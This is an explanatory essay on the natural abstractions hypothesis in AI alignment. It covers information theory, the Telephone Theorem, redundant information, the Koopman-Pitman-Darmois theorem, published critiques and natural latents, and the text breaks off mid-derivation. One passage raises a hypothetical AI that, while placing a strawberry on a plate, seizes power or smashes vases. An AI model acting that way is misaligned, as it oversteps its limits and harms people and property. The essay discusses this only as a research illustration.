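# The Natural Abstractions Hypothesis: What It Assumes About the World, and Whether Language Models Can Learn It

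## The hypothesis and the three claims inside it

The natural abstractions hypothesis is that a fairly small set of high-level concepts, such as "tree", "gear" or "temperature", can summarise the physical world, and that many different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will arrive at roughly the same set. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 2021. It uses ideas from statistical physics and information theory. Most people interested in it want to know whether an advanced AI would use concepts that humans could recognise.

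In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. A road map, for example, keeps the junctions and distances but leaves out the hedges. A natural abstraction is one that many different observers should end up using because of how the world is structured. An observer here is any system, whether human, animal or machine, that senses its environment and predicts it.

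### A gas in a box

A sealed four-litre box holds 10²³ molecules of gas at 27 °C. A complete description of the gas, called its microstate, needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 6 × 10²³ numbers. But someone who wants to know how hard the gas pushes on the walls can ignore nearly all of them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure (P), volume (V), the amount of gas in moles (n) and temperature above absolute zero (T) through a constant (R). For this box, it gives a pressure of about 104,000 pascals, slightly above that of the air outside. The values of P, V, n and T define a macrostate, which is the group of all microstates that share them.

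A few numbers are enough because the molecules move chaotically. Wentworth usually explains this with perfectly elastic balls in a box. Each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction, so the uncertainty grows exponentially. An error that starts at one nanometre and doubles at every collision reaches about a metre after thirty collisions, and by then the original measurement is useless for locating the ball. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box, and for an ideal gas, those three quantities determine the temperature and pressure.

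In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked where the uncertainty comes from, given that the laws in this picture are deterministic. Wentworth answered that many different states of the balls look the same to a person with a ruler, and that a person has far too few atoms to store the state of everything else. He also gave an example in binary, in which an observer reads the first ten digits of a chaotic system's state at every step. The ten digits at step two depend on the first eleven digits at step one, the ten at step three depend on the first twelve digits at step one, and by step one hundred they depend on digits past the hundredth. The observer measured only the first ten. Chaos therefore destroys detail only for observers with finite instruments, and philosophers of physics dispute whether such observers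 discover the gas variables or choose them. The summary also has limits, because a draught inside the box would make local measurements useful.

### Entropy, mutual information, conditional independence and latent variables

The formal side of the hypothesis depends on four notions, which one small example can illustrate. Suppose a box of gas is either hot or cold, with equal probability, and nobody can look inside. A sensor at each end gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and the two sensors' errors are independent.

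Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. Its formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. The box has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If the odds were 90 to 10, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because guessing the likelier value would usually be right.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X before learning Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, measured in bits. Reading one sensor moves the odds on the box from 50–50 to 90–10, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47. The reading therefore carries 0.53 bits about the box.

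The sensors also carry information about each other. Both show "hot" 41% of the time, compared with 25% for two unrelated sensors, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. Suppose somebody opens the box and finds that it is hot. Each sensor then shows "hot" with probability 0.9, and both do with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, so one reading no longer helps to predict the other. This is conditional independence, in which two related variables become unrelated once a third is known.

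The third variable here, the true state of the box, is a latent variable, or latent. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain the observations but that is not directly observed, so an observer has to infer it. Two "hot" readings together raise the probability that the box is hot from 50% to almost 99%.

Wentworth's account of abstraction applies the same pattern to pieces of the world that lie far apart. Let X be a resistor in a circuit, Y a capacitor some way off, and Z the wires and air between them. Noise in Z wipes out nearly all information about the molecules in X before it can affect Y. Only a small summary f(X), the relation between voltage and current, gets through, so knowing f(X) predicts Y as well as knowing all of X. Given the summary, the remaining details of X and Y are independent. Wentworth's later theory of natural latents gives exact conditions for such summaries.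 A water bottle can be summarized in a similar way, as he noted on AXRP. It contains something like a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

### The statement of 2021

The idea was already in place a year earlier. In a 2020 post, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth called a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information about a thing that matters to anything far away, and if the summary does not depend much on what exactly "far away" means. The distance can be in space, in time or along a chain of causes. The 2021 statement turned this into a hypothesis with three parts, each with its own name:

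- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning ways of building a mind, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

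Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. One could test them by simulating something realistic in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether there is little of it and whether a person would recognise it. He thought convergence was more a question for theorems, with experiments to show which theorems to look for. These experiments would train different systems in an environment whose abstractions are known, then look for those abstractions inside the systems. His long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form. Running it on the real world would test whether it returns objects that people recognise.

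His first piece of evidence for abstractability was the practice of science. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen variables gets the same speed every time. This is a good argument that low-dimensional summaries exist for the systems that science handles well, but it is weaker evidence about "most physical systems", because scientists prefer to work where a dozen variables are enough.

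The wording has softened since 2021, when the summaries were described as "exactly" the concepts of ordinary people. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides for Wentworth's Topos Institute talk, claims only that most human concepts work this way, and in the AXRP interview he allowed that people sometimes miss the natural boundary. He suggested that one symptom is people repeatedly confusing one another when they use the same word, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He did not count the old classification of whales as fish as such a case. Whales sit at the edge of two real clusters, resembling fish in body shape and mammals in their genes and metabolism, and clusters can be well defined even where their borders are not. He conceded a larger gap in mathematics, since "group" and "field" in algebra are surely natural concepts, but a theory about information that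 travels through physical space does not cover them.

The convergence claim is less precisely defined. Filan asked which minds count as the "wide variety", and Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not address the question yet. Until somebody specifies the class, finding two systems with different concepts is only weak evidence against the claim, since a defender can always say that one of them falls outside the class.

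By early 2023 nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth had tried some small checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, but he said that he was still looking for the right definitions and that moving from infinite idealised systems to finite ones had proved harder than he expected. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the topic. It lists newer work including Wentworth and David Lorell's research on natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation.

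### How the claims come apart

People often speak of the hypothesis as simply true or false, but any of its claims can hold where another fails.

Abstractability can hold without human-compatibility. Wentworth's first follow-up experiment used randomly wired networks as artificial worlds, with each variable a weighted sum of others plus noise. He took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. These worlds abstract very well, so the result supports abstractability. But nobody has a concept for a region of a random network, so the result isn't evidence for or against human-compatibility.

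Even if the world abstracts well and human concepts are the right summaries, convergence can still fail. A computer with enough capacity could predict whatever happens in a forest by simulating it molecule by molecule, with no component that corresponds to "tree". A system could also behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between, an example Wentworth himself raised on AXRP. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a system shares our concepts. Wentworth suggests two reasons it might share them anyway. Systems with limited capacity can't carry every detail along, and both evolution and machine learning favour solutions that still work when the data or the system's own settings change a little. This seems plausible for the systems people actually build, but Wentworth has not yet proved it.

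Minds can also converge on features that people do not use. Networks trained to label photographs respond to faint patterns that human viewers never notice. A network trained on images in which only these patterns still predict the label classifies ordinary photographs well, and networks of other designs learn the same patterns. Agreement among machines therefore does not prove agreement with people. One can reply that still photographs are a poor sample of the world and that richer data would lead networks to use the features people use.

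Convergence could occur without abstractability if the systems learned from a common source. A system that learns to predict English captions for pictures has to pick up the categories of English, because the captions use them. Two such systems would share those categories even if the world could not be summarized compactly. This possibility complicates any evidence from models that learned from human text.

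Finally, human-compatibility could hold even if most of the world abstracts badly. People might have good words for the minority of systems that can be summarized with a few variables, such as solid objects and gases, and get by without them for the rest. Critics of the hypothesis point to the social sciences, where they say no one has found anything like the dozen variables that describe the sled.

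### Trees, people and human values

The hypothesis has a practical motive. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about the states of the quantum fields that make them up. Instructions to an AI therefore have to refer to high-level things, and the AI has to identify the same things the speaker meant. If its concepts match ours, researchers may be able to find them inside the network and use them to understand and direct what it does.

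The way children learn words gives the hypothesis some support. A baby can learn the word "apple" after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits (Wentworth used a megabyte, which makes the numbers larger), and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example at best halves the candidates, so a learner with no prior preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong inductive bias, meaning that they prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. Natural abstractions would explain where this bias comes from, but so would the similarity of human brains, and the argument doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

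Having the same concepts as humans would not make an AI safe. Wentworth's example is a system whose only goal is to put a strawberry on a plate. If it had the right concept of a strawberry, it would produce a real strawberry, but that concept would not stop it from seizing power or smashing vases in the process.

Whether human values are natural abstractions is a harder question, and Wentworth's position on it has changed. *Alignment By Default* begins with the observation that a molecular simulation of a few humans would contain their values, just as a simulated forest contains trees, but would give no one a way to locate them. Trees are easier to locate in real neural networks, where a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, often responds to them. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would learn to represent human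 values in some similarly simple form. He answered the objection that values are a jumble of evolved rules of thumb by arguing that trees are an evolutionary jumble too, and that humans "have values" in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

The same post sketches how this might help. Engineers would train the predictive system further on rough data about what people want. With luck, the system would use the model of human values it already had, because that would be the easiest way to fit the data. The data would have to be good enough to make values the best available guess, but too poor to reveal the quirks of how the engineers collected it. Wentworth warned that no data may meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple form was there to begin with, and the whole path about 10%.

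When another writer later quoted the 70%, Wentworth said he had meant it as the probability that the natural abstractions hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He now put that probability at 85% or higher. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction. The 2020 text does attach the 70% to values themselves, so his reply reads as a change of mind at least as much as a clarification. Both figures are one researcher's degrees of belief and aren't based on any measurement.

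For example, two people from distant cultures may share the concept of liberty, as freedom to act on one's own will, but disagree about why it matters or how much safety to give up for it. The concept is an input to their values, and their values are how they weigh it. Wentworth named this kind of variation between cultures as the main reason to doubt that values are natural abstractions. Justice may be less likely than liberty to be a natural abstraction, because human ideas of it probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, which an observer could not work out from the rest of the world. An AI might thus acquire every concept in a moral argument and still have no particular reason to settle the argument as any human would.

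## What the world must be like for the hypothesis to hold

For two observers to share a concept, the world must contain something that both can find. If every molecule of a forest mattered equally to everything around it, the forest would have no short summary, and a person, a crow and a computer would have no particular reason to agree on "tree". Wentworth's argument that such summaries exist assumes that things mostly interact with their neighbours, that most information about them fades with distance, that a few numbers can express the information that remains, and that an observer can recover those numbers from many different places.

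### Four assumptions

Physical interactions are mostly local, and this is one of the best supported regularities in science. A hot toaster warms a thermometer across the kitchen only through the air and radiation between them. Quantum mechanics is a partial exception, because measurements on two entangled particles can match more closely than any local mechanism allows, however far apart the particles are. *Tsirelson's Bound and the Quantum Monogamy Bound from Global Determinism* (2020) takes this result, known as Bell's theorem, to mean that the laws of nature involve some sort of nonlocality. But nobody can use entanglement to send a message, and interactions with the surroundings disrupt entanglement between everyday objects almost at once, so it hardly affects toasters or trees. Without noise, locality also does little to limit how much information travels far. For example, a fibre-optic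 cable works through local interactions but delivers nearly every bit.

It is a theorem that information about a thing can't grow as it passes from neighbour to neighbour. How quickly it fades with distance is a physical matter, and depends on how much noise and chaos there is along the way. In a gas it fades extremely quickly. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one molecule an hour from now. Knowing the gas's total energy gives a distribution of likely velocities, and also knowing the position of every molecule to a millionth of a metre would barely change that distribution. Only an observer with almost perfect knowledge of every molecule, and enough computing power to simulate them all, could do better. Observers of very different ability would therefore all end up using the energy.

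The hypothesis assumes that what survives is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can express it. This clearly holds for some systems, but for most it is a conjecture. In Wentworth's random networks, regions of 110 variables shared only a handful of dimensions. Another small example, in the slides for his Topos Institute talk, lists the singular values of a covariance, which measure how much shared variation lies along each independent direction. They start at about 598,000, then drop to 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so one number would capture nearly all the shared variation. These toy systems show that low dimension is possible, but not how common it is.

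The same information regularly turns up in many places for solid objects and for kinds of thing with many members. Any patch of a spinning gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning, and any of a great many pencils shows that pencils usually have a graphite core. Nobody has proved the more general claim that the hypothesis needs, which is that every natural abstraction is repeated in this way and most other information is not.

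### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and the last player announces a garbled version. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats physical influence in the same way. The original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on form a Markov chain, which means that each message screens off the earlier ones. If you know what the fifth player heard, also knowing what the first four heard doesn't help you predict what the sixth will hear.

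Leon Lang later wrote out an exact version of the central step in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, for messages with finitely many possible values. The argument runs as follows:

1. Information about the start can't increase from one link to the next, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). A player can repeat or garble what came in but has no other access to the original. This is the data processing inequality.
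2. Mutual information can't fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must settle towards some limit, so the loss at each link shrinks towards nothing.
3. A link loses no information exactly when the messages on either side of it support the same beliefs about the start. In symbols, P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of messages that can occur together.
4. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for those beliefs, that is, the probability of each possible original given message n. This function keeps everything in Mₙ that bears on M₀. In the limit fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) agree, so any information that survives travels in a quantity that neighbouring links have in common.

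Wentworth calls such a shared quantity a deterministic constraint. In the game, it might be the length of the message, if every player scrambled the words but kept the length the same.

A single bit shows how quickly information can be lost. Suppose the original is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and each player has a 0.1 probability of passing on the opposite of the value they received. After n links, the last bit matches the first with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which determines the mutual information between them.

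| Links | Chance that the bit still matches | Bits of information about the start | Bits if every copy is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 | 1 |

A lower error rate only delays the loss. With a 1% chance of error at each link, about 0.013 bits remain after a hundred links. In the exact chain, the beliefs fₙ stay at 100–0. In the noisy chain, they drift towards 50–50 whichever bit arrives, so neighbouring links come to agree, but the belief they share is uninformative.

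To apply this to physical objects, Wentworth draws nested boundaries around a thing, called Markov blankets. What is inside each blanket can affect what is outside only through the blanket itself. For the toaster, the blankets are successive layers of air. The air is cooler than the toaster, but this predictable difference loses no information because an observer can correct for it. Random variation from small air currents does lose information. The blankets can also follow one another in time. For a sealed box of gas, each blanket is a snapshot of all the molecules, and over many snapshots only information about energy, the number of molecules and volume survives.

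Many imperfect copies can together carry information indefinitely, as Wentworth's own example with string shows. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and keeps repeating the process. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ, so no string ever exactly matches its parent. Yet the average length in each generation stays close to the average in the one before, because the errors partly cancel across more and more strings. The variance of the average grows by σ²/2, then σ²/4, then σ²/8, and the total never exceeds σ². After any number of generations, the strings are therefore still at least as informative as one measurement of the original with an error of standard deviation σ.

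The theorem proves less than its applications might suggest. In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that he called uncharitable, Lang reduced the theorem to two points. To predict the start of the chain from a later message, it is enough to keep the probabilities that the message implies for the start, and those probabilities eventually stop changing much. He considered the first point a tautology. He also objected that the theorem fixes one end of the chain and moves the other away, so it describes what can be learned about one particular thing from increasingly distant layers. That doesn't establish that one summary of a nearby thing would work for predicting everything far away.

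### Information that many places share

Part of that gap arises because different ways of drawing the blankets give different ideas of "far away", and potentially different summaries. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) removes this dependence by focusing on information that an observer could recover after losing any one part of a system.

The procedure starts with a set of variables, their joint probability distribution and an actual value for each. At every step it picks one variable and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given the current values of the others. The redundant information is whatever can still be inferred about the original values from the final ones after a very long run. Statisticians use nearly the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending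 on the starting values, whereas Wentworth is interested in any dependence that remains.

Suppose a slip of paper records how a coin landed. If the record is always right, we can discard either value and recover it from the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each new draw of one value from the other has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and the original value is gradually lost, as the whispered bit was.

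A less tidy case is a stick that many people have measured. Suppose there are n measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation σ. One round of the procedure redraws the stick's length from the measurements and then redraws the measurements from the new length, which shifts their average by roughly σ√(2/n). With a million measurements, a hundred rounds shift the average by only about 1.4% of σ. With a hundred measurements, ten thousand rounds shift it by about 14σ, and the original length is lost. Whether the length is preserved therefore depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds grows faster. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the procedure eventually erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth therefore works with infinitely many variables, and he left it to a future mathematician to work out how to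 take the limits.

Under that assumption, the procedure gives two results. First, if variables interact directly only with their neighbours, they still do so once the redundant information is fixed. Second, far-apart parts of the system are independent given the redundant information, whichever sequence of nested blankets defines "far". For a gear, this splits a description into the overall rotation, which can be worked out from any patch of the gear, and the vibration of individual atoms, which affects only nearby atoms. Wentworth only sketched the proofs and expected them to contain subtle but fixable errors.

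Redundancy is not enough to pick out human concepts. If a system consists of unrelated variables that each appear exactly twice, all its information is redundant, but it has no interesting summary. Redrawing many variables at once would leave only information with many copies, but someone then has to decide how many variables to redraw. Redundancy also fails to exclude combinations of concepts. Any patch of a gear is enough to determine its speed and temperature, and therefore also the square of the speed times the temperature, which people have no word for. To exclude such combinations, the hypothesis needs a separate claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Wentworth later moved to natural latents, which state the redundancy condition without endlessly redrawing variables.

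### What follows if a short summary exists

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a result in statistics from the 1930s, concerns what a system must be like to have a short summary. Suppose somebody draws a million numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and wants to estimate its mean and variance. The sample's mean and variance contain all the relevant information in the data, so statisticians call them a sufficient statistic. For a normal distribution, two numbers are enough however large the sample is, but most families of distributions have no sufficient statistic that stays the same size as the sample grows.

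The classical theorem identifies the ones that do. For independent samples from a single distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which has the form

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) · Π h(Xᵢ).

Here Θ stands for the unknown parameters, Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the data affect estimates of Θ only through the sum of the terms g(Xᵢ). The theorem requires that the range of possible values not depend on the parameters. Without this condition, the theorem would fail for numbers spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, where the largest observation is a sufficient summary but the distribution is not in the exponential family. The summary must also be a reasonably smooth function of the data, since otherwise one could pack a million numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits.

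Wentworth extended the theorem to systems whose variables are neither independent nor identically distributed, as long as each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers contains everything relevant to the parameters, then nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. When each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a computer circuit built from two-input gates, k is about 6, so a ten-number summary of a million variables would leave fewer than 360 exceptions. Exponential-family distributions are comparatively easy to compute with, which Wentworth needed for an algorithm that could find the abstractions in a simulated world.

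But the theorem assumes that a short summary exists, so it can't be evidence that one does. Nor has anyone connected the theorem to redundant information. Wentworth hoped to show that, once the redundant information is fixed, what remains of a system always has the exponential form, and in 2022 he believed he had a proof. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review of the whole programme by Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, reports that he later told them the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the claim was wrong too.

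Short summaries may also be possible in more systems than the classical theorem allows. *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that an observer can compress data without assuming the observations are independent, as long as their order doesn't affect the conclusion. Its construction also covers some power laws, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. But the condition is restrictive. It holds for repeated coin flips but not for the pixels of a photograph, because shuffling them destroys the evidence that the photograph shows a cat.

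### The objections of Chan, Lang and Jenner

Chan, Lang and Jenner supplied full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. They think it likely that most possible abstractions are useless and that sensible observers would ignore them, but they argue that the theorems do little to support that conclusion.

One objection is that the theorems describe infinite distances or infinitely many variables, whereas people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy or to anything at the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the infinite limit would discard the gear's speed along with the jiggling of its atoms.

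Dice show how a small system can differ from a large one. If two dice add up to 5, seeing one of them reveals the other exactly, so knowing the total doesn't make them independent. If two thousand dice add up to 5,000, seeing one reveals almost nothing about any other. Windows, trees and gears fall somewhere between these cases, and the theorems give no estimate of how close these objects are to the limit.

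Wentworth agreed completely with this objection. He replied that finite versions had been a major focus of his for a couple of months, and that he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know how to handle approximations properly. He has also accepted that in some infinite systems the mutual information differs from the value that ever larger finite versions approach, so those systems can't approximate large finite ones.

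The critics suggest looking for plateaus, ranges of distance over which information hardly falls. Information about the gear's atoms would disappear within a fraction of a millimetre, while information about its speed would hold steady for many metres before disappearing. Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, sketches an unpublished result of Wentworth's that works for finite systems. Suppose a thousand variables together carry at most 10 bits about some target, and someone removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The losses add up to no more than 10 bits, so at least one removal must lose 0.01 bits or less. Since no other removal at that point would lose more, the other variables can almost make up for the loss of any one of them. The result is modest because the information left at the plateau might be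 close to zero.

Another objection is that the theorems don't prove everything people conclude from them. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the abstractability claim "basically proven" if his proofs held up, while noting that he hadn't yet addressed the dimension of the summary. But the claim is that the summary has few dimensions, and the Telephone Theorem puts no limit on its size. The theorem holds even for a chain that passes on everything. Wentworth conceded this, replying that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimension, which was arguably not true in general. Since then, support for the low-dimensional part of the hypothesis has come from examples and the success of science rather than from a theorem. Two months after the critique, he published *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), which proposes a better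 foundation than the Telephone Theorem.

The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles tend to sit on the same side of a wall, so that the position of each is a clue to the other's. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. In simple cases neither of those is a clue to the other, so the redundancy disappears although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth replied that locality settles the choice of variables. In his view, variables that mix distant patches of space are unreasonable, and a creature's senses wouldn't mix them that way by default, while changes of description within one patch make no difference. The critics weren't fully persuaded, because the centre of mass of a large object mixes all its particles and is a reasonable variable. Wentworth's answer has some precedent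 in physics, where researchers trying to define the separate branches of a quantum state also use spatial locality to choose their variables. It doesn't yet provide a rule for finding the right variables in an arbitrary system.

The lack of experiments worried the critics most, because Wentworth had said from the start that the hypothesis was mainly empirical. He and a colleague had tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, but the attempt basically failed. He reported better results when trying to find local abstractions in a network that generates images, but he had published neither experiment. The appendix proposes a test on handwritten digits. A researcher would train a model of what such images look like, redraw an image pixel by pixel for a long time, and check whether a six remains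 a six. If the digit and perhaps the style of handwriting survived while the details of individual strokes changed, the redundant information in the image would correspond to something that people recognise.

Wentworth liked the proposal. He replied that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly and was not yet trying to convince anyone. He added that the open details were the ones where it's hardest to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. This is a reasonable way to run an early research programme, though it gives other people little evidence for judging the hypothesis. It would also explain why he trusted the hypothesis more than his published results could justify.

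### A hash, a pack of cards and a society

Systems that meet the assumptions in an awkward way are a good test of how much follows from them. One example is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a digest. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the digest to the file. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the digest's bits.

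Someone who has only the cryptographic digest of a random one-megabyte file can't predict any single bit of the file better than by guessing, even though the digest looks like an excellent abstraction on paper. They can only check whether a file they already have is the same one. A computer calculates the digest through local steps with practically no errors, the digest is tiny compared with the file, and websites can publish it in thousands of places. It also carries close to 256 bits of mutual information about the file. But mutual information includes whatever an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, and real observers have limited computing power. Chan, Lang and Jenner make the same argument with scrambling functions that lose no information but are infeasible to undo. Wentworth had already listed deterministic computation as a loophole in his proof, and he agreed with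 them that a complete theory has to cover how a system encodes information. Some versions of information theory account for computing limits, but it is an open question whether the results about abstraction carry over to them.

The hypothesis can also be true but have no content, as it is for a well-shuffled pack of cards. A pack can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so it takes about 226 bits to specify one. Each imperfect shuffle destroys part of that information, and after enough shuffles the original order is no help in predicting the present one. The Telephone Theorem applies, but the information that survives in the limit is zero bits. All observers who can't follow individual cards will agree only that every order is equally likely. If someone had removed the queen of spades beforehand, that fact would survive any amount of shuffling and would be worth having a concept for.

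The hypothesis holds only if most details are lost and a few quantities last. If the world mixed everything and conserved nothing, it would have essentially no natural abstractions, and if it had no noise or chaos, every detail would matter everywhere and no short summary would be adequate. Gases and gears clearly meet both conditions, but the theorems don't guarantee that forests or economies do.

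Societies are harder because they break several assumptions at once. A central bank's announcement reaches millions of people within seconds, so physical distance is a poor guide to who influences whom. The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem is useless in such a network, because if each person responds directly to a thousand others, a ten-number summary allows up to ten million exceptions, which is more than the population of most cities. People also work hard to prevent noise by printing laws, backing up files and correcting one another's quotations, so a text can travel across a continent or survive for a century nearly intact. Social information is therefore often very redundant without being low-dimensional.

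Wentworth's answer to the problem of size is that a concept can point to a large summary without containing it. The genetic sequence that trees of one species share is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still refer to it, reason about it and learn more about it. "The tax code" would work in the same way. This keeps the code as a natural abstraction but weakens the claim that such summaries are small. Some social quantities are small, such as the price of wheat, from which a baker can infer a good deal about distant harvests. But societies as a whole have no known counterpart to the sled's dozen variables, which counts against extending abstractability to them.

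People can also make a concept matter far away by acting on it. A credit score is an arbitrary formula, but once thousands of lenders use it, it helps predict who will live in which house. Any kind of observer studying that society would have good reason to learn the concept, but an observer studying a society whose lenders used a different formula would learn a different concept.

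## Natural latents: when two minds' concepts can be translated

Two people can predict the same events equally well while explaining them with different unseen things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave this problem its classic form in a 1975 essay, *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one but predicts the same observations. This conflict is harmless, because a two-line dictionary turns one book into the other. But Quine believed that our overall theory of the world has rivals that predict equally well but that we would see no way to reconcile with it using a dictionary.

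A small example shows how a dictionary between two minds' concepts can fail to exist. Two lights on a panel are each on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. Alice and Bob both think a hidden switch controls the lights. Alice thinks the left light always matches the switch and the right light differs from it 10% of the time, while Bob thinks the reverse. Both predict that the lights will be on together 45% of the time, off together 45%, and mismatched in each direction 5%, so no record of the lights could show who is right. But Alice's switch always matches the left light and Bob's always matches the right one, so the two switches differ 10% of the time, and you can't be sure of the position of Alice's from the position of Bob's.

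In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions on Alice's latent that guarantee it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. This means that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Whether two minds' concepts can be translated depends on two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, and let Λ (capital lambda) be a latent.

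- Mediation: the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that one part still carries about the other when Λ is known.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

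A natural latent satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because past rolls help predict future ones only by revealing the bias. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any patch shows it. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and it mediates between well-separated chunks because their detailed states are independent given the temperature.

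Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A latent that copies the whole of X₁ mediates perfectly, because nothing about X₁ remains to be learned from X₂. A constant, which always has the same value, is perfectly redundant because nobody needs to look at anything to know it. Mediation pushes a latent to contain more, and redundancy pushes it to contain less. The two lights show what happens when no latent can do both:

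| Latent for the two lights | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, left light (bits) | Redundancy error, right light (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's switch (matches the left light) | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Bob's switch (matches the right light) | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A switch that each light gets wrong 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

Each light carries only 1 bit, so all these errors are large. The third row describes another model that predicts the same behaviour, with responsibility for mismatches split equally. This spreads the error more evenly but doesn't remove it.

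### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if one latent Λ mediates between the parts and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. For two parts the exact proof is short:

1. Since Λ′ is redundant, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, Λ′, which must therefore be independent of itself. If it takes some value with probability p, independence requires p = p × p, so p is either 0 or 1.
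4. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value once Λ is known.

Informally, any information that the two parts share has to pass through the mediator, and both parts share everything in Λ′.

The approximate version replaces certainty with a limit on the remaining uncertainty:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

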